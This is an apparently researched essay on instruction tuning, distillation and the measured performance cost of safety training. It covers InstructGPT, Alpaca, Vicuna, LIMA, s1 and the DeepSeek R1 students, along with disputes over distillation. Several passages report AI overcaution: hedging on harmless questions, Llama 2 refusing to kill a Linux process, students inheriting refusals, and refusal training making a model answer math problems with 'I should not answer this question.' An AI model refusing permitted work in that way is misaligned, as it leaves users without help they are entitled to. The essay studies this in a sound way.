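The more detailed ratings suggest that avoiding harmful content explains little of InstructGPT's lead. Sexual content, violent content and abuse of protected groups were so rare in the answers that the researchers found no significant differences between the models. InstructGPT was better at following instructions and keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. It was also more truthful on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, adding information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with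 41% for GPT-3.

OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it readily follows harmful instructions. When they asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3 responded with more questions, including one about getting away with murder. When told to complete sentences in a biased and offensive way, the largest InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 (average toxicity scores of 0.40 and 0.29). It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but not without that instruction.

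InstructGPT thus lacked the restriction that advocates of uncensored models object to most. In early 2022, OpenAI described getting models to refuse certain instructions reliably as an open research problem. In an appendix to the study, the researchers warned that a model trained to refuse might over-generalise and turn down innocuous requests. Llama 2 made this kind of mistake in 2023, when it refused to kill a Linux process.

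Raters did reward one kind of caution, which was hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. In this small example, the raters' guidelines made answers less useful for reasons unrelated to preventing harm, since the question was harmless.

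### Why the large model lost

The larger model, GPT-3, was a base model that OpenAI had not tuned to answer requests. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options without choosing one, although it answered properly in about half of their repeated attempts.

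A rater who wants a story will prefer a mediocre one to a list of assignments, no matter how much the model that wrote the list knows. So the result is good evidence that tuning is valuable, at least to customers who want to type an instruction and get an answer. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that tuning did more for customers than a hundredfold increase in size, and that for this kind of use, further tuning would be a better investment than larger models.

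Raters preferred InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3, so the result can't show that safety training makes a model perform worse. It also can't rule that out, because the two models differ in all of InstructGPT's tuning, most of which taught it to be helpful. Isolating the effect of safety training requires comparing models that differ only in that training, as later experiments on the "safety tax" did.

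### Losses on public benchmarks

Tuning did lower scores on public language tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They worried that such a tax would give people a reason to use models that were more capable but less aligned. Sernau later expected users to make a similar choice.

They called the version with ordinary text prediction mixed back in PPO-ptx. It maximises

objective = average reward + γ × average log p_new(pre-training text)

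where the second average covers passages drawn from the text on which OpenAI had originally trained GPT-3. The reward pulls the model towards answers that raters like, and the added term makes it costly to become worse at predicting other kinds of text. The researchers set γ at 27.8 and used eight passages for every answer the model generated, which doubled the training time. Adding the passages made little difference to raters' preferences. Unless they specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the PPO-ptx models.

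The scores below are from tests whose prompts included worked examples. PPO refers to reinforcement learning without the added text. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. In SQuAD v2, it answers questions about a passage, and in DROP, it answers questions that require reasoning over one. The scores for SQuAD v2, DROP and translation measure overlap with reference answers.

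| Test | GPT-3, 175B | PPO, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 6B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 29.4 | 23.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 27.7 |

Without the added text, the largest model lost almost 18 points on SQuAD v2 and 13 on translation. Adding the text eliminated the loss on SQuAD v2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, and left the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

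The remedy was less effective when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model scored 13.1, and InstructGPT scored 15.2. Supervised tuning alone had lowered the score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning cannot be responsible for most of the decline. Part of the decline may come from the scoring method rather than a loss of ability. The F1 score measures how closely an answer's words match a short reference answer, so a tuned model that replies in full sentences could lose points for correct answers. Worked examples show the model how brief to be. The researchers did not test this explanation.

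Tuning also raised some scores. On RTE, which tests whether a conclusion follows from a passage, InstructGPT scored 66.8% without worked examples, compared with 56.3% for GPT-3. Tuning lowered scores on particular tasks, and the size of the drop depended on how the researchers tested for it.

The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for drift instead of adding old training text. They tested this on the smallest model, using GPT-3 itself as the reference and raising λ to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the model's answers scored much lower on the reward model. The scores probably stayed low because the penalty covers only answers to customers' prompts, so it gives the model little guidance on anything else. The old training text came from the much broader collection used to train GPT-3.

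These losses are an alignment tax, but they provide very little evidence about a safety tax. OpenAI had trained the model on customers' tasks, with helpfulness as the raters' first priority, and had not taught it to refuse. Training meant to make a model more helpful can therefore make it worse at translation.

### Tuned models of different sizes

The same table shows the effect of size among models that OpenAI tuned in the same way. InstructGPT's scores rise with size on all four tests. The largest version scores 26 points higher than the smallest on HellaSwag and about 12 points higher on SQuAD v2.

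The small model that raters preferred to GPT-3 scored well below it on every test in the table. It was better at doing what people asked but worse at translating, reading closely and picking a sensible continuation. Raters were judging answers to customers' everyday requests, and even a small model could write acceptable answers to many of these. The gap in ability would have mattered more with harder requests. Preference and ability can differ in later models too. Türkoğlu describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which training on selected conversations improved a model's ratings as a conversationalist but hardly changed its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

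This limits what the study can contribute to the argument over open and closed models. ChatGPT and its competitors are tuned, so customers of closed models do not normally choose between a small tuned model and a large untuned one. Open and closed models both now have the advantage that let a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, so a small open model has to catch up with a large closed one in some other way, for instance through better training data. GPT-3 is also very old by current standards. The ratio of 135 to 1 reflects how poorly base models of that period followed instructions, and does not show how much size matters among today's chatbots.

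### Earlier benchmark evidence from FLAN and T0

Two research groups had already found that tuned models could beat larger untuned ones on tests with fixed answers, where scores do not depend on raters' tastes. Both groups rewrote existing language tasks as written instructions, tuned a model on some types of task, and tested it on types it had not seen.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters tuned on more than 60 datasets. FLAN was built from the base model of LaMDA, the conversational system that Google later hesitated to release. With no worked examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For this comparison, the researchers used the instruction wording that had done best on a separate set of questions, which helped FLAN somewhat.

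The gains depended on the task and the size of the model. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. Many of these tests asked the model to complete a sentence, which a base model already does. The same tuning made models with 68 and 137 billion parameters better at unfamiliar tasks but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have used up their capacity learning the training tasks.

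Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got a better result from a small model. Their T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Tuning improved even a 3-billion-parameter model. They attribute the difference from FLAN to their base model's different design and pretraining, and to more varied wording in their instructions.

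T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. On HellaSwag, much of the gap came from the instructions. When the researchers removed them and let T0 complete the passage, its typical score rose from 34% to 58%. Prompt wording also affected GPT-3, which scored 58.8% on RTE with the wording its developers had published but close to chance with nine other wordings. Part of the benefit of tuning may therefore be that a model responds more reliably when people phrase the same request differently.

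OpenAI later compared the three approaches by tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Academic collections are full of classification and question answering, which are easy to score but made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academic datasets also rarely contain as wide a range of requests as real users send.

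## Small open models trained on the answers of closed ones

In the spring of 2023, developers tried to bring small open models up to the level of closed ones by distillation, in which a weaker "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Vicuna and Koala, whose ratings Sernau cited in the Google memo, were both students of ChatGPT. Their ratings suggested that anyone could copy a closed model for a few hundred dollars.

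### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) gave one of the first recipes for training a small open model on a closed model's answers. The Stanford team started with LLaMA 7B, the smallest of the base models that Meta had just released. They gave text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model, 175 human-written instructions with answers as examples and asked it for more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 in fees. They then trained LLaMA 7B to reproduce the answers, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

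The training is ordinary text prediction, applied to the teacher's answers. For each token of an answer it lowers

loss = −log p_student(next token | instruction, answer so far)

The loss is 0.69 if the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training reduces this loss, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, whether or not it is true.

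Five of the Stanford researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the model whose answers it was trained on, without knowing which answer was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The raters had built one of the two models and the test was small, as they acknowledged. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

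LMSYS, a group from Berkeley and other universities, collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so it didn't need to pay for ChatGPT's answers. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that tuning LLaMA 13B on these conversations cost around $300.

These prices cover only the last step of training. LMSYS used eight A100s for a day, or 192 chip-hours. By its own comparison, training the LLaMA 13B base model took 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many. The prices also leave out what OpenAI had spent on ChatGPT. Sernau's comparison of $100 with Google's $10 million was therefore between the price of adjusting an existing model and the price of a whole one.

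### The chart in the Google memo

The memo's best-known chart came from the Vicuna announcement. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, gives its scores as 68% for LLaMA-13B, 76% for Alpaca-13B, 92% for Vicuna-13B, 93% for Google's Bard and 100% for ChatGPT. Sernau had added labels showing that Alpaca came two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after that.

LMSYS had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, chose ten from each, and collected answers from all five chatbots. It then showed GPT-4 two answers at a time, one from Vicuna and one from another model, and asked it to score each out of 10. Over the 80 questions, ChatGPT scored 693 points and Vicuna 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's total.

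LMSYS reported no direct comparison between ChatGPT and the other three models, but those models' percentages match a calculation based on their scores against Vicuna. LLaMA scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%, and 74% of Vicuna's 92% is 68%. The same steps give 76% for Alpaca and 93% for Bard. The calculation is shaky because GPT-4's marks for Vicuna depended on the other model in the comparison. Vicuna earned 704 points against Alpaca but only 638 against ChatGPT.

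The scale also gave weak models high scores. LLaMA scored 68% without any instruction tuning, so Vicuna's 92% can't mean that it could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. It also said that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics and might get facts wrong.

### The imitation study

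*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published in May 2023, tested this kind of evidence. It cited the published memo as an example of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. Its eight authors included all seven of Koala's developers, who were therefore examining their own earlier approach as well as other people's.

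The researchers call the method "imitation" to distinguish it from older forms of distillation, in which a developer knows how the teacher model was built and can usually train the student model on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders see only ChatGPT's finished text. The researchers collected a varied set of that text, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

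About 70 crowd workers then compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were surprised by how good the students seemed.

Tests with fixed answers gave a very different picture. On MMLU, on a programming test called HumanEval and on Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the students were no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes worse. Adding more conversations did not help. The accuracy figures for Natural Questions show how much the choice of training data mattered:

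| Training on ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Varied conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%, 11 points above the larger base model. Training that model on questions like those in the test closed 7 of those points, while training it on a much larger set of general conversations widened the gap. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests, so format may explain part of the loss, as it may have when InstructGPT lost points on DROP. They also warn that training a student model on answers it lacks the knowledge to produce can teach it to guess.

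Crowd workers liked the student models because the models had picked up ChatGPT's style. To measure the similarity, the researchers compared each student's answer with one from ChatGPT, using a second ChatGPT answer as a baseline. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, on a second attempt, 83%. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the student's.

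In one example, the researchers asked ChatGPT and the student model how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on an older method. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student model's was completely wrong, but a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would be unlikely to notice.

GPT-4's grades followed the same pattern as the crowd workers' ratings, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. This undermines the Vicuna chart, because a grader that responds to style will overrate a model trained on ChatGPT's style. The small models still followed instructions far better than their base models, which is a gain for users, but it is not the near-equality in ability on which the memo's argument depends.

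A larger base model improved results on all three tests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models, since copying could close the gap only with a far larger and more varied set of answers. Their experiments used only direct copying and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't show what a stronger student model or a more selective method could achieve.

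### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

Another May study, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), suggests that open developers did not need ChatGPT's answers to produce a good chatbot. The researchers tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning or answers from a closed model. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

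Raters compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than the other model's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

The fairest comparison for LIMA was with a version of Alpaca that the researchers built on the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, even though it had trained on 1,000 examples and Alpaca on 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003. In experiments with a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers improved the results, but more examples of the same kind did not.

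This led Zhou and colleagues to propose the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Gudibande and colleagues reached much the same view from the failures of their student models. If it is right, a model learns little besides style from copied answers, and a developer can teach it that style using other sources.

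LIMA's results are a weaker test of the hypothesis than they look. They come mostly from preference ratings, which the imitation study found can be swayed by style. The researchers and their colleagues also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge significant contact between the people who wrote those prompts and the people who wrote training examples. When they checked 50 answers by hand, they found that half were excellent and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA is therefore a good assistant, but these results give little evidence of how its knowledge compared with GPT-4's.

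### Reasoning models as teachers

In 2025 distillation produced gains that style cannot explain. The new teachers were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the student models trained on both the chains and the answers. Developers tested the student models largely on mathematics. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a confident tone does not raise a model's score.

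In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's closed Gemini Flash Thinking model work through them. They discarded faulty items and questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 that covered many subjects and tended to need long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on these questions and Gemini's answers took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Only about 54% of the answers in the set were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the Qwen model to learn the process of reasoning.

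They also controlled how long the student reasoned. When it generated the marker that ends the reasoning, they could replace it with the word "Wait", after which the student often found and corrected a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%.

DeepSeek used far more data, training Qwen and Llama student models on about 800,000 samples from its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and notes DeepSeek's finding that its students outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the students with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

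The table compares two 32-billion-parameter students with larger models. The scores for DeepSeek-V3 come from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the rest come from Muennighoff and colleagues. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is the graduate-level science test on which Vals AI later tested Fable 5.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
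| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32B | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 32B | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

The student model s1 solved 17 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8 for the model it started from. Thirty problems is a small sample, but s1 also improved on the 500 problems of MATH500. It beat o1-preview, a closed model that OpenAI had launched the year before, at competition mathematics, and it is small enough for a well-equipped university to tune in under half an hour.

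The students gained less on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, where s1 remained 14 points behind o1-preview. This is probably because the questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, and a student still depends on its base model for knowledge.

DeepSeek-V3 has 21 times as many parameters as the R1-distilled Qwen model and was only a month older, but it scored 33 points lower on AIME. This comparison has the same flaw as the one between InstructGPT and GPT-3, because the small model had been trained to reason at length and V3 had not. R1, which is V3's base model with that training added, beat the small model on all three tests, so size still mattered when both models had been trained to reason.

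These results are more consistent with the 2023 findings than they might seem. Gudibande and colleagues found that copying worked for a narrow task and that a better base model helped with everything. The student models of 2025 were trained for the narrower task of reasoning through problems, and they started from a much stronger base. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, so that the 1,000 examples merely activated it, and they compare their result with LIMA's. Training on all 59,000 examples did not clearly give better results than using the selected 1,000.

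The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation was routine in Chinese industry by late 2026. The article carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese companies and universities were using OpenAI's models to build training data for Qwen and other systems. The review concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

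### Disputes over copying

OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to develop competing models with its answers, one reason Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research. The dispute became much more serious after DeepSeek released R1, when OpenAI accused the company of distilling its models (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter of 12 February 2026 in which OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get around its access limits.

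Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says distillation is generally legitimate and that leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to rivals distilling Claude secretly and against its terms.

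The US government took up the complaint, and in September its agencies accused six Chinese companies. China rejected the charges and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to hold back China's AI industry, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports. Chinese officials had already told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. Critics also say the American companies trained their own models on other people's books and articles without permission. According to a report that Tom's Hardware cites, the American company Thinking Machines used answers from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as early training data for its model Inkling.

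The accusations include more detail about how much text was bought or copied than about what the recipients gained from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how far China's AI sector depends on distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Outsiders cannot settle this because Moonshot publishes K3's weights but not its training data.

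VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. He expects measures against distillation to slow the tuning of intermediate releases, and limits on computing power to affect the large training runs behind flagship models. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Sernau had expected cheap tuning by volunteers to overtake large models, but the best-known open developers of 2026 still depend on expensive training runs of their own.

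Fear of copying has also given closed developers a new reason to restrict their products. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which prevents users from altering a conversation's history and so makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Customers with innocent reasons to edit that history can no longer do so. The motive is largely commercial, though Anthropic also presents distillation as a threat to national security.

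### Refusals that pass from teacher to student

Even if a small, free student model almost matched ChatGPT, that would give an advocate of open models only weak evidence that restrictions had been holding ChatGPT back. Vicuna's good answers imitated answers that ChatGPT gave with all its safety training in place. If that training had badly damaged ChatGPT's answers, the answers of a student that copied them should have been worse too. Gudibande and colleagues also note that the teacher's ability sets a rough upper limit on what an imitator can do.

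A good student model also doesn't prove that safety training left its teacher's performance intact. Without that training, ChatGPT might have been better, and so might the open models trained on its answers. Vicuna differs from ChatGPT in its base model, size and tuning, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's refusals on its performance. The R1 students provide even less evidence about closed models, because their immediate teacher was itself an open-weight model.

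Students can also inherit a teacher's restrictions. As Gudibande and colleagues trained their students on more of ChatGPT's text, the students produced less toxic language on a standard test and learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. They gained no factual accuracy, so a copy of ChatGPT could acquire its refusals more easily than its knowledge. The toxicity test did not measure how often the students refused harmless requests, but when Hartford removed refusals from training data, he complained that students inherited this behavior. A few examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse. Zhou and colleagues included only 13 full or partial refusals in LIMA's training data, and LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

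Anthropic, by contrast, predicts that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. It has long favoured export controls against China, which gives it an interest in saying so, but the prediction is consistent with the findings of 2023. A student model learns to refuse only if its training data contains refusals. The ShareGPT conversations covered whatever ChatGPT's users had asked about, but someone who wants a teacher's skill at mathematics or code can collect only answers on those subjects, or delete the refusals as Hartford did.

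Safety classifiers do not pass to a student model, because they stay on the developer's servers. DeepSeek's tests of R1 give an idea of how much difference that can make. The company asked the model 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination and other sensitive subjects, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and refused 5.6%. With DeepSeek's external filter, the unsafe share fell to 8.5% and refusals rose to 27.3%. The filter does not come with the downloaded model or with students trained on its answers. DeepSeek advises developers who build services on open models to add a comparable filter.

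## Experiments that add safety training and measure the loss

Researchers can better measure how safety training affects performance by taking one finished model, training it to refuse harmful requests, and giving it the same tests before and after. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, or Vicuna with ChatGPT, cannot isolate that effect. Since 2025, several research groups have run before-and-after experiments on open-weight reasoning models. The losses they measured range from almost nothing to about two-thirds of a model's average score, depending mostly on what the refusals looked like and how the researchers trained the model on them.

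*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of an alignment tax, in 2021, when the concern was that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones. OpenAI measured such losses in InstructGPT a year later, but it had not trained that model to refuse.

### The Safety Tax experiment

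Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a successor to s1, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taught to reason with 1,000 examples. Reasoning training had made the model much better at mathematics and science but much less safe. When the researchers asked it 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection, a moderation program judged 60.4% of its answers harmful, compared with 16.7% for the Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues had built it from.

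The researchers then trained all of s1.1-32B's parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. They did this with two sets of refusals, starting from the original s1.1-32B each time. In DirectRefusal, which they assembled themselves, every example has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. The other set came from SafeChain, another group's collection, in which the model thinks for several paragraphs about what is wrong with the request before declining.

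| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training the model on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but cut its average accuracy nearly in half. It then scored below the original Qwen model on all three tests, so safety training had removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added. Training on reasoned refusals lowered average accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

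The average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 MATH500 problems. After training on SafeChain, the model solved 9 AIME problems instead of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After training on DirectRefusal, it solved 244 MATH500 problems instead of 458, a drop too large to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek32B is the R1-distilled Qwen model, and LIMO32B is a model that another group had trained to reason.

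| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful answers before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56% | 40.40% | 54.55% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.49% | 34.85% | 41.41% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Training on direct refusals lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. DeepSeek had trained its model on about 800,000 samples, so even extensive reasoning training did not prevent the drop from training on 1,000 refusals.

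With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost only 1.01 points, or two of the 198 questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because the SafeChain answers, which came from a larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written. But the model became only slightly safer. LIMO32B lost 8 points with SafeChain and still gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

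### Refusing and thinking less

Reasoning models do well on hard problems because they think at length. DirectRefusal contains 1,000 examples in which the thinking is one sentence long, so it may teach a model to think less as well as to refuse. One way to separate these effects, which Huang and colleagues do not report trying, would be to train another copy of the model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and answers. If that copy got just as bad at mathematics, the short thinking would be to blame rather than the refusals.

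Thinking less can also make a model look safer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this without training, by starting each answer with an empty thinking section so that the model had to reply at once. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of safe answers from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies. Some of DirectRefusal's effect on safety may therefore have come from teaching the model to skip its reasoning.

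Jiang and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the missing control. To build the SafeChain dataset, they took 50,000 requests and generated five answers to each with the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They kept a request only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified all five answers as safe. This left 40,000 requests, 55% of them harmless. They then made a second dataset that paired the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, without a long chain of thought.

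Training on GPT-3.5's answers did much more damage than training on the reasoned answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.3% before training, 39.6% after training on the reasoned answers and 14.5% after training on GPT-3.5's. On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.6% before training, 83.2% after training on the reasoned answers and 70.0% after training on GPT-3.5's.

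Because the requests were identical, the difference must come from the answers. The lack of reasoning is a likely cause, since most of the requests were harmless and gave GPT-3.5 no reason to refuse. But GPT-3.5's answers also made the models much safer (the smaller model scored 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 53.4% with the reasoned answers), so the models probably learned to refuse more as well as to reason less, which makes the effect of reasoning hard to isolate.

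A model may also keep an ability but stop using it. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same model, and its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They found that its replies to harmless requests that sounded dangerous relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety examples. They say this habit also explains why the trained model's answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's.

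A model that responds to an equation with "I should not answer this question" gets no marks, even if it could have solved the equation. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of their models' wrong answers were refusals. Their experiment therefore shows that crude safety training can make a reasoning model far less useful for mathematics, but not how much mathematical ability the model lost.

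### The gains reported for SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues concluded that training on SafeChain preserved performance. Across two models and six tests, eight of the 12 scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 13 AIME problems, up from 5, while the 7-billion-parameter model solved 10, down from 12. The smaller model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 39.0% to 63.4%.

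The gain on HumanEval probably doesn't reflect better programming ability. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 89.6% for the same 7-billion-parameter model before any safety training, so a score of 39.0% must be largely due to the test conditions. Jiang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token and added a penalty for repetition, because the models tended to repeat themselves on coding tests. Training may have made the answers suit these conditions better without improving the programming. Training on GPT-3.5's answers raised the same score to 62.2% but severely reduced the model's performance on LiveCodeBench.

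Huang and colleagues say their results contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, but the experiments used different data and mostly different models. Jiang and colleagues used all 40,000 examples, including about 22,000 with harmless requests, and trained models distilled from R1 on answers from a larger model also distilled from R1. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all with harmful requests, and mainly studied s1.1-32B. When they trained a model distilled from R1, it answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly. The studies therefore agree that training an R1-distilled model on reasoned refusals from a closely related model does little harm to its reasoning, although it also improves safety only modestly.

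### A separate safety stage

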